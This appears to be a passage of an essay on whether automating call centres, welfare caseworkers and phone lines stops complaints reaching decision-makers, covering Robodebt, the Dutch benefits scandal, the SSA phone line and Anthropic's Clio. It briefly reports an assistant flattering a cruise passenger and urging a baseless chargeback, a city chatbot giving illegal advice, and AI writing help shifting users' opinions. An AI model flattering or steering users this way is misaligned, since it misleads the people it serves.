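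In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a less drastic use of AI than replacing staff. A software company gave its customer support agents a tool that read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. Using data on 5,172 agents, they found that access to the tool increased the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and less skilled agents.

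A company can therefore get much of the savings and still employ someone who reads every complaint. The study was not designed to measure whether that person still passes on what she reads. An agent who finishes sooner might use the time to write to the engineers, but her manager will more probably give her more chats. And an agent who accepts a suggested reply after a quick glance may be less likely to notice that she has sent the same one six times that day.

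Customers became less likely to ask for a manager when the agent had the tool. This is good news if the agents were solving more problems. But a customer who asks for a manager also takes the complaint directly to someone with more authority, so managers may have learned less about what was going wrong.

### Questions that software makers no longer see

Companies rarely publish their complaint logs, so it is hard for researchers to compare complaints before and after automation. Programming help is a useful parallel because much of it used to happen in public. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions, and the people who make a programming tool can read those questions to learn which parts of it confuse users. When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, the tool's makers don't see the question.

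*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian-language and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, for which ChatGPT was a less practical substitute. After ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an estimated 15.6% relative to these four sites. Votes on posts hardly changed, which suggests that the remaining posts were about as good as before. The published version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), put the fall at about 25% within six months.

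The questions that disappeared were mainly the easy ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to classify a random sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. These are shares, so the number of advanced questions also fell if the total fell by more than about 72%. The easy questions declined mostly in popular topics, where AI models had the most material to learn from.

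A beginner who asks an AI benefits by getting an answer in seconds, but the toolmaker loses useful evidence. A thousand beginners asking the same simple question is better evidence that the instructions are unclear than one expert with a rare problem. Call centres could lose similar evidence. If a chatbot handles all the routine contacts, staff will hear only about unusual cases, although the fault that affects most customers is likely to appear in the routine ones.

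Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, challenge the broader claim that people have stopped asking each other for help. They compared 26 Reddit communities for practical advice on subjects such as law, money and computers with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts were not common enough to have hidden even the smallest decline that others had reported for Reddit.

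They also ran their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because some kinds of community were already growing faster than others. They criticize the Stack Overflow study because comparing the site with other websites can't rule out causes that affected only Stack Overflow. This criticism is fair and makes the 25% figure less certain. But Han and colleagues found no similar change in the mix of topics between 2019 and 2022, and the questions that disappeared are the ones AI answers best, so ChatGPT is the most likely cause of at least part of the decline.

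The Reddit result may simply mean that substitution depends on the subject. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), by Burtch, Lee and Chen, found no decline in Reddit's developer communities either, and they suggest that social ties protect a community. Programmers can also test an AI's answer by running the code, which nobody can do with advice about a lease. Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI than do now.

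### What happens to people who maintain free software

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* examines how AI affects the people who receive feedback. Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change, and volunteers or small teams maintain much of it. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program and an AI agent writes it, choosing which open-source packages to use. The person may not know which packages the program contains, so she doesn't read their documentation or report their bugs.

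Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of how AI agents affect software maintainers. Many maintainers depend on direct contact with users for their reward, which can be reputation, job offers, consulting work or sales of related products. In the model, that reward shrinks in proportion to the share of use that goes through AI agents. If 70% of use goes through agents, maintainers lose 70% of their reward per user and release 70% fewer packages. AI also cuts the cost of writing software, but only by about 12%, enough to offset a loss of roughly 11% of the reward.

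The result depends on who uses the AI. When only professional developers use it and users still deal with maintainers directly, more projects start and their average quality improves. This resembles giving a support agent a new tool rather than replacing her.

Koren and colleagues' model is a theory of incentives, and they did not count bug reports before and after AI. They give the example of Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for designing web pages. Downloads have kept rising, but its creator says visits to the documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Tailwind advertised its paid products in that documentation, so fewer visits meant fewer sales. Tailwind is one project and may be an extreme case.

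A software maintainer could stop hearing from users who would have described real bugs, yet still receive many reports of bugs that don't exist. Koren and colleagues cite the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who said that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated junk. Volunteers spent hours checking weaknesses that didn't exist.

### Don't chatbots keep a better record?

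A good objection to this argument is that chatbots keep a full record of what customers say, while staff forget. A transcript preserves the details that a worker loses by filing a call under "billing query". It also preserves complaints about the chatbot itself, whereas a human worker might prefer not to report complaints about their own work. Once the energy company discovers the double charge, it can search old transcripts for everyone who mentioned it and pay them back, which would be impossible if it had to rely on what staff remembered.

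But a transcript is only as informative as the conversation. In the Parloa poll, 43.9% of those who had tried to get round a chatbot did so by shouting "human" or "person". A company that reads the transcripts of those calls will learn that the customer was angry but very little about why. A good worker would have drawn out the details. A chatbot designed to do that could too, but one built to end conversations quickly probably won't.

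Some complaints are never recorded. The pharmacy customer who would rather sit in traffic than use a chatbot leaves no transcript, and neither do people who refuse to use one again after a bad experience. A company that studies only its chatbot's logs will overestimate customer satisfaction, because the least satisfied customers have stopped using the chatbot.

Another weakness is that a company may review a call too late to help the caller. A recording of Wang's call to the lock manufacturer would have documented that a family was locked out with a baby, but it would have helped her only if someone had heard it within the hour. Staff deal with the individual problem and learn about the general one at the same time, while a company that reads transcripts at the end of the month only learns about the general problem.

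Software can search transcripts for patterns far faster than any person, so companies need not get worse at recognising patterns in complaints, but the manager in charge of the chatbot may not want to look. In the example with the hidden button, the company has 1,000 transcripts describing the same double charge and a dashboard showing 85% containment. If the manager's bonus depends on the dashboard, searching the transcripts can only cause her trouble, much as honestly reporting a mistake would cause trouble for the call-centre worker who made it.

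## What happens when public agencies automate caseworkers and phone lines?

An energy company that ignores complaints will lose some customers, and eventually someone in the finance department will ask why. A welfare office gets no such warning, because its clients can't switch to another provider. They can only complain, and if they give up, the office loses no revenue. It may even save money if they also stop claiming benefits.

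Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, made a similar point in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He called the clients of welfare offices, schools and police forces nonvoluntary, and argued that these agencies lose little by failing to satisfy them. But he wrote mainly about the caseworkers, teachers and police officers who work there. They never have enough time for everyone, and their instructions are often vague or contradictory, so they develop routines for deciding whom to see first or how much proof to ask for. Lipsky argued that these routines add up to the policy the public actually gets.

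Some of the street-level bureaucrats Lipsky describes favour easy cases or people they like, and they discourage others by making them wait, so taking away their discretion can protect clients. But it also gives them less reason to ask questions that can reveal the agency's own mistakes. A caseworker who has to decide whether to accept a late form will usually ask why it is late, and she may learn that her office has been posting forms to old addresses.

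### From the counter to the software

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed the handling of student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official decides each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, she types in the facts and the computer guides her to a decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles ordinary cases. A camera photographs a speeding car, and software identifies the owner and issues the fine.

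The people who remain design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. Much of the discretion has moved to the designers, who decide, for example, what the software will count as income. When a caseworker misreads a rule, she harms her own clients, and some of them will come back to argue with her. The same mistake by a designer may harm everyone the rule covers, without the designer meeting any of them. People who dispute a decision argue with the help desk, whose staff can explain it but often can't change it.

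Other researchers doubt that technology removes so much discretion. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, Aurélien Buffat (2015) contrasted the "curtailment thesis", that computers reduce the discretion of front-line staff, with the "enablement thesis", that technology is one influence among several and that both staff and clients can use it to their advantage. For example, staff may still choose what to enter, and a client who has read the rules online can argue her case better.

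The two camps are partly talking about different tasks. Some software helps a caseworker look up a client and leaves the decision to her, while other software issues decisions by itself. Eubanks calls automated decision-making notoriously ineffective for outliers and edge cases. Those are also the cases in which a caseworker would learn most by asking questions.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

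Official inquiries have examined two failures of automated or mass administration in detail, though neither involved today's AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, and the Dutch tax office used risk profiles in deciding which parents to investigate. The cases are useful because investigators reconstructed who raised concerns, who heard them and what happened next.

Australia bases income support on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but employers report those earnings to the tax office by the year. The Department of Human Services had long compared the two sets of records. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview by Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry. She explains how the department used to handle discrepancies. Each year it picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. A compliance officer read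 each one, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, the department sent the person the employer's figure and told her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or confirmed the figure because it was correct for the year, software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. In any fortnight where the average was too high for the benefit she had received, the department treated the excess benefit as a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

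Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. For the other 13 fortnights, she has no work and receives a benefit of $500 each fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | $500 | $50 |
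| Benefit she received | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |
| Demand, with 10% penalty | $0 | $6,435 |

Averaging gave a correct result for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but not for people with irregular work, who are more likely to need a benefit for part of the year. Students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as the inquiry's expert pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

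A compliance officer would probably have learned in one phone call that the woman had been out of work for six months, but the department had cut that step to save money. Employees setting up the system left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and officers were told to send callers to the website. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. Some had moved house since claiming, and others thought they had finished dealing with the benefits office long ago.

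Robodebt's designers treated a client's failure to reply as grounds for raising a debt. By late January 2017 the department had used averaged income to demand money from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Automation also made the scale possible. The first plan was to review 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

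### What the staff said

Some staff objected early. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. She told them officers had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, because she feared others were misleading Campbell about how much the process had changed.

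Another worker went to a journalist in January 2017, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The worker said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. Within 15 minutes, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, dictated comments for the journalist that did not address the incorrect debts. The department called the worker's claims incorrect, although it had recognised that it needed a manual check. Its briefings to the minister during 2016 had reported how many reviews it had completed and how much money it had saved, but had left out the staff's concerns.

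Managers knew that staff were uneasy, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people whom the royal commission had referred for investigation. In August 2016 the department tried to reassure staff by releasing a recorded conversation in which a manager said the department's lawyers had been involved "from day one". The report also describes a manager, Scott Britton, who had resisted launching the online system while its faults remained. He went on leave that September, learned that it had gone live without him, and found a job in another department.

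In November the department gave complaint handlers a tick-box marked "Potential Systemic Issue" to flag problems with the scheme. In principle this was a good feedback channel, since it asked staff to identify patterns as well as record complaints. In January 2017 Karen Harfield, the official in charge of the rollout, suggested declaring a major incident and checking whether the scheme's original assumptions still held. By her account, her superior angrily told her that this was not her decision.

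### Why correction took until 2019

Several people outside the front line also had the information needed to stop the scheme. The Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, had received a legal warning before the scheme began.

| When | Who raised the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging |
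| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the scheme's legality | Officials misled him, and in April he reported that the system followed the law |
| Several dates | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt | The department dealt with those individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
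| 2019 | Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court | The government consulted its solicitor-general and, in November, stopped relying on averages alone |

The court cases worked because they forced the government to answer. Before then, it could settle or correct cases one at a time. In November 2016, for example, a department lawyer recommended dropping a $2,495 debt rather than defending it before the tribunal. Defending it would have cost more than the debt, but the lawyer also noted that a hearing might bring up the averaging process. Dropping the debt helped the person who had it, but it also avoided a ruling that could have helped everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

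Officials also treated the deaths by suicide of people who had received demands as separate cases. Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that the royal commission found these deaths may have led to internal reviews of each case, but not to a review of the whole scheme.

The correction came more than three and a half years after Taylor's first warning and five years after the lawyers' warning. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. It had also needed to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries, because the online system meant to make them unnecessary worked so badly.

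The anti-corruption investigators concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. They cleared the other four people and found too little admissible evidence to refer the two for prosecution. Other officials stayed silent for reasons besides dishonesty. The Australian Public Service Commission concluded that almost all the officials it examined had failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged. According to SBS, it also found that senior leaders at the department had created an intimidating culture.

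### Dutch parents and the missing few hundred euros

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Human officials ran the scheme, and its worst feature was a rule that left them little room for judgement.

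Under an "all or nothing" approach, a parent could lose the whole allowance over a small error. A parent who received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 might have to repay all €10,000. Officials also acted against whole groups of parents, accepting the risk that some had done nothing wrong. Parents who officials decided had acted with malice or gross negligence couldn't arrange to repay in instalments.

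The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), dates the first warnings it examined to August 2013, when officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment called full repayment a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. Letters to the minister followed that winter. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on several hundred families whose payments the tax office had stopped, but ministries treated this as an isolated case they had already resolved. The administrative courts also upheld the harsh approach until October 2019.

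The inquiry committee listed several reasons for the delay. More than one ministry was involved, so none had to take responsibility for the problem. Officials feared bad publicity and the legal and financial consequences of admitting a mistake. They also had court rulings that seemed to support them. The committee's remit covered ministers and the most senior officials but not lower-ranking staff, so its report is better evidence of what leaders did with warnings than of how many warnings front-line staff sent.

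A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and law", 2024), examined why the scandal had happened and blamed budget cuts for worse service. Agencies also budgeted on recovering wrongly paid benefits, which gave them a reason to look for fraud even where none existed. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that people who struggled with forms found it harder to get help as services moved online. The inquiry committee recommended a right to personal contact with the government.

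Information did sometimes reach parliament through party politics. Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024) records a debate on the second inquiry in which a speaker recalled the MP Heerma's testimony about a separate law on benefit fraud. Aldermen from Heerma's party, who help to run Dutch municipalities, had told him about the problems the law was causing. MPs used such reports from aldermen to question the ministry, but they made little difference because the ministry kept giving the same answers.

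The government has since struggled to identify whom it harmed. Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in 2024, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the finance ministry paid at least 20,000 people who were not victims. At €30,000 each, that would total €600 million. The first inquiry had found substandard record-keeping in every ministry it examined, which probably made victims harder to identify.

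### Channels that are missing and channels that nobody heeds

Robodebt's designers removed one feedback channel when they left the phone number off the letters and ended the officer's conversation with each client. Feedback still came through Taylor's emails, the tick-box and the tribunal, but people with the power to act ignored it. In the Netherlands, digitisation and cuts made help harder to reach, and the warnings that did arrive were ignored for years.

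These problems need different remedies. A phone number would have let more people explain that they had been out of work, and officers could have corrected many debts. But it would not have made Campbell's department act on Taylor's emails. An agency that has ignored its staff for a year may respond to criticism by opening a new complaints line, and it could ignore those complaints too.

They also leave different evidence. Investigators could reconstruct the warnings about Robodebt because people had put them in writing, but nobody can reconstruct the calls people would have made if the letters had included a phone number. An agency that reviews only the complaints it received will therefore tend to overlook the channel it removed.

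Managers ignored their staff long before computers, but automation made ignoring them more harmful. A month's delay in heeding a warning would have meant about 1,700 more reviews at the old rate, but it meant more than 80,000 letters at 20,000 a week. Automation can also give managers an encouraging number, such as completed reviews, while removing from the process the people who could explain what lies behind it.

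### The Social Security phone line

Public agencies now also use AI to answer the phone. In August 2024, the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, moved its national phone line to a new platform with a chatbot that talks with callers and answers 74 common questions. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's watchdog, shows what happened to calls between October 2024 and September 2025.

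| Outcome | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automated services handled the call | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled the call | 33 million | 35% |
| The caller hung up, or a callback failed | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

The agency served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before. Automated services work day and night, so someone who only needs to check the status of a claim doesn't have to wait for the office to open. The new system can also hold many more calls before it turns people away. These changes help callers with simple questions, and they probably left employees more time for other callers.

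Some of the extra callers may have been people who would once have given up. But the audit counts calls, not people, so it doesn't show how many new people the agency reached. A new law affecting 3.2 million beneficiaries also increased the number of calls early in 2025. And for some months the agency counted each automated answer as a separate call, so the total for automation may be too high.

Waiting times also fell. The agency's main measure, the "average speed of answer", dropped from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September. The largest proportional drop came in July, when the average fell by 44%, from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. That month the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees from its local offices to the national line each day. Auditors did not examine how the reassignment affected people who came to those offices in person.

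The measure also leaves out a lot of waiting. Most people who reached an employee had accepted an offer to be called back, and the agency counted their wait as zero minutes, although they waited 109 minutes on average. Including this time raises the year's average wait to reach an employee from 15 minutes to roughly 93. The higher figure overstates the inconvenience, because waiting for a callback is much less unpleasant than listening to hold music, but 15 minutes understates it. Neither figure includes the calls that ended without any service.

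Outsiders have also found the agency's phone service harder to check. The agency published 13 additional phone statistics in March 2025 but had removed most of its measures by July, including the wait for a callback. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that it had changed the measures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). That concern is fair, since a person who sees a two-hour wait may not call, but the statistics also let advocates and members of Congress notice when the service was getting worse.

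The auditors confirmed that the published figures were accurate, and the Social Security Administration promoted this finding in a press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). But accurate figures can still measure the wrong thing. In January 2026 the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2026) still listed service delivery among the agency's most serious challenges and said that the agency needed to improve its phone, online and office services.

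### What the agency learns from automated calls

The agency offers people a survey after they speak with an employee by phone. Of those who answered the question, 87% said the agency had resolved their problem on first contact. People who dealt only with the automated service, about half of everyone served, don't get the survey. They can leave feedback on the agency's website, but callers have to find the page and explain what went wrong on the phone.

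The missing survey matters because the agency can count a call as served even if it didn't help the caller. The agency separately counts people who hang up before getting an answer or completing a task, and there were 3.8 million of them between May and September. But someone who hung up after getting an irrelevant answer would apparently count as a success, as they would in a company's containment rate.

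Employees may be hearing less from callers. Automated services handled about 300,000 calls a month in the year before the change and almost 2.9 million in the year after. Based on the totals, employees seem to have taken about 4 million fewer calls than before, but this estimate is rough because the earlier figures came from a different phone system and the auditors did not check them.

The agency told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of calls with both employees and automated services to find problems, and that it uses what it learns to train staff and improve its answers to common questions. This deliberate search could partly replace what employees used to notice. If many callers ask about a form the chatbot doesn't recognise, a reviewer can add a 75th answer. The audit covered only phone service, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer would also tell the people who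 wrote the form.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City's chatbot for business owners gave wrong answers, a problem its users were much less likely to notice than being unable to get through to an agency. The city launched it in autumn 2023 under Mayor Eric Adams to explain local rules. When reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it, it responded that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. It also got the rules on housing vouchers and cash payments wrong and failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

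A café owner who asked the city's chatbot about tips would have got a confident but wrong answer and had no reason to complain. Her staff might have noticed money missing from their pay, but they wouldn't have known that the chatbot was responsible. Only someone who knew the law would have spotted the error in a transcript. A clerk might have given the same answer, but a colleague could have overheard and corrected it.

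The warning therefore came from reporters, who knew enough to ask questions whose answers they could check. Adams promised to fix the chatbot. The city corrected some answers, told users not to treat them as legal advice, and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. Readers kept testing it and finding mistakes.

In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced he would close the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable". His spokesperson said a member of his transition team had read the reporters' work and suggested the closure as a way to save money. Mamdani put the cost at about half a million dollars, and the city had a $12 billion budget gap. The reporting reached someone who could act on it only after about two years and a change of mayor.

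New York City employees may now get a more direct way to report such problems. *NYC Council Introduction 1066* (2024), which the council approved 47 to 1 in December 2025, requires the city's technology department to study how automated tools affect civil servants' jobs. The department must include the feedback the city has received from employees and send its findings to the mayor and the council's speaker. Employees who discover a fault after the study ends will need another way to report it.

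## Can AI carry preferences and complaints upward better than people do?

Human intermediaries often do a poor job of carrying preferences and complaints upward. Slum leaders in Jaipur prefer to help established residents over newcomers, congressional aides misjudged public support for background checks on gun sales, and managers at Australia's benefits agency ignored warnings from their own staff. An AI system could lose much of what people tell it and still do better. It can also do things no caseworker can, such as read every message an agency receives in a year.

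### Reading a million conversations

The AI company Anthropic built a tool called Clio to learn how people use its chatbot, Claude. Users sent Claude millions of messages a day, far more than staff could read, and many were private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company used Claude to read the messages instead.

A model writes a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description for the group. A check then removes any group whose description reveals private information. The remaining groups form a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones without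 knowing in advance what to look for.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year.

Clio also revealed faults that users may never have noticed, and so could not have complained about. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to flag conversations likely to break its rules. The researchers compared these flags with a model's ratings of how worrying each group of conversations was. They found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, and also wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players who had typed in a monster's combat statistics.

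Clio looks for patterns across all conversations at once, while call centres rely on workers to remember them. Nobody has compared Clio with the support staff who might have noticed the same problems, so its findings don't quite refute the strong claim that replacing people destroys the upward flow of feedback. They fit the weak claim well, because Anthropic had to build Clio before it could learn any of this.

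### Common problems and serious ones

Clio discards small groups of conversations because a topic that only a few people raised could identify them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep.

Suppose an energy company has a million conversations, of which 300 are about a double charge. If it analyses a random 100,000, it will find about 30 of these complaints, too few to pass a cutoff of 50. Analysing all million would cost about $490 at Clio's rate and would keep the group. But a group of 40 customers stuck at the same menu would still fall below the cutoff.

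A larger sample doesn't help when a fault is rare and dangerous. If 12 customers said a new meter smelled of burning, a call-centre worker would report it without waiting for more complaints. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, including very consequential ones. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. An energy company could similarly have a model score every message for danger and send the highest-scoring messages to a person, however few there were. It would have to accept less privacy for those customers and decide what counts as danger.

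Protecting users creates other limits. Clio does not support analysis by location, so it could not show that a cluster of late payments all came from one town. Anthropic's published results leave out business customers, so they would not include a complaint typed into a bank's chatbot that runs on Claude. The summaries can also be wrong, since a model may miss sarcasm or give a mixed group a label so broad that it hides the important part. A manager would learn little more from a group called "billing problems" than from the "billing query" that a rushed worker picks from a menu.

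Conversation logs contain only what users chose to bring up, so AI companies have started to ask people directly. In December 2025 Anthropic used Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about working with AI. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes similar earlier projects. In one, by the news organisation Rappler, a language model questioned focus group members, asked follow-up questions and summarised the answers. In another, a chatbot talked to people one at a time about a public issue and reduced each conversation to a few values the person seemed to hold.

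An AI interviewer can ask when a problem started and what changed, as a good call-centre worker does, but with thousands of people at once. However, people have to agree to be interviewed, and whoever runs the project chooses the subject. Lazar and Manuali also observe that reducing a whole conversation to a few values loses much of what the person said.

### Help with writing the complaint

Some people have a good complaint but can't put it in a form that an official will accept. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of this work AI does, using 687,241 complaints to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. Their method estimates the share of a large body of text that AI wrote or heavily edited, without judging any single complaint. It wrongly attributed to AI about 1.5% of the text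 written before ChatGPT existed. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

The share reached 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates than the state median, compared with 17.4% elsewhere. New technology usually spreads first among educated people, so Liang and colleagues suggest that AI may be helping people whom companies had been less likely to hear. But the share was also higher in highly urban areas, at 18.2%, than in the rest, at 10.9%.

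These figures describe areas rather than individuals, so the same pattern would appear if a credit repair firm used AI to write complaints in bulk for clients in less educated areas.

Liang and colleagues left open whether AI-written complaints get better results. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim studied this question with more than 820,000 complaints to the same regulator. Companies were more likely to offer some relief when a detection tool flagged the complaint as probably written with AI help. People who think of using AI may also keep better records, which could explain some of the difference, but Shin and Kim's experiments suggested that AI editing itself makes a complaint more persuasive. Their data come from the early years of ChatGPT, when polished letters were less common than they are now.

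*Using AI to write complaint letters?* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) is much less encouraging. Couch-Friedman is an ombudsman columnist who helps travellers in disputes with airlines, hotels and cruise lines. Companies often ignore the AI-written letters she sees, which sometimes cite laws that don't exist and nearly always end with inflated demands, accusations of fraud and a deadline.

A cruise passenger bought a $25,000 ring on board, regretted it when she got home and asked Claude about it. Claude told her that she had paid too much and was a victim of predatory sales practices, and advised her to dispute the charge with her credit card company, though she had received the ring. A competent adviser would have asked whether the shop had misrepresented anything and, if not, told her that regret is not grounds for a refund.

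People come to Couch-Friedman with disputes they haven't been able to resolve, so her cases don't show how often AI letters fail, but they do show how a chatbot's help can differ from a caseworker's. A caseworker who helps someone write a complaint also checks whether it makes sense, which saves the ministry time and makes it take the caseworker's next letter more seriously. A chatbot that accepts the user's version of events improves the writing, but the recipient still has to check the complaint.

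### Speaking for someone who is afraid to

An AI system could also pass on complaints that workers are afraid to make, without revealing who made them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in South Korea.

The researchers divided the participants into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose a team leader or a contractor in an online chat. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer the safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bolder one. They also told the junior that the seniors would decide her bonus, so disagreeing with them was risky.

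Each group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI raised its own objections to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI a private message, and the AI would reword it and post it as its own. The seniors did not know the juniors could do this, so they couldn't tell that some of the AI's objections came from a colleague. The table gives the juniors' average answers on seven-point scales and the average length of what they typed.

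| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI raised its own objections | AI also passed on the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel seems to have led juniors to write more, although this result was not significant under a stricter statistical test. The channel also left them feeling less safe and more excluded. In interviews that may explain these feelings, several seniors said they had ignored the AI's points because an AI had made them, so juniors watched the group dismiss their arguments and could not defend them. One junior said the AI had made her idea sound too formal. Others worried about who would be responsible if the AI's version changed the decision.

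Only 12 juniors used the private channel, for 20 minutes each. They had to wait eight messages for the AI to speak, which added to their frustration. The experiment used GPT-4o, which is weak by current standards. A better model would probably reword messages more skilfully, but it might have had no more success with the seniors, who objected to the speaker rather than to the quality of the arguments. Lee and colleagues found that juniors did better when the AI made its own arguments, because they no longer stood out as the only person who disagreed.

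In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent called Emily that asked people after a meeting how it had gone, then passed on anonymous feedback before the next one. The recipients knew that a colleague might be behind the feedback. In a laboratory study with 28 people who already worked together, Emily made speaking times more equal and improved the meetings.

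Houtti and colleagues then tried Emily for several weeks with ten people at a small consulting firm. They had designed the agent so that it could not reveal who sent a comment, which meant employees couldn't judge how much weight to give it. For example, a remark that someone talks too much means something different from a colleague who wants to contribute than from a rival. The employees ended up using Emily mainly to reflect on their own behaviour.

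### What changes when AI rewords a message

A claimant might write, "they keep changing my money and I'm scared to open the letters." An AI assistant could turn this into a request for clarification about inconsistent payments. A clerk can deal with that request more quickly, but it leaves out the claimant's fear, which may have been the best evidence that the office's letters were doing harm.

AI can also change people's opinions while helping to express them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a model that favoured one side. Their texts moved towards the model's position, and so did the views they gave in a later survey. If people wrote to an official with this kind of help, the official would not detect the model's influence by asking them whether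 the letters were accurate, because they would say yes.
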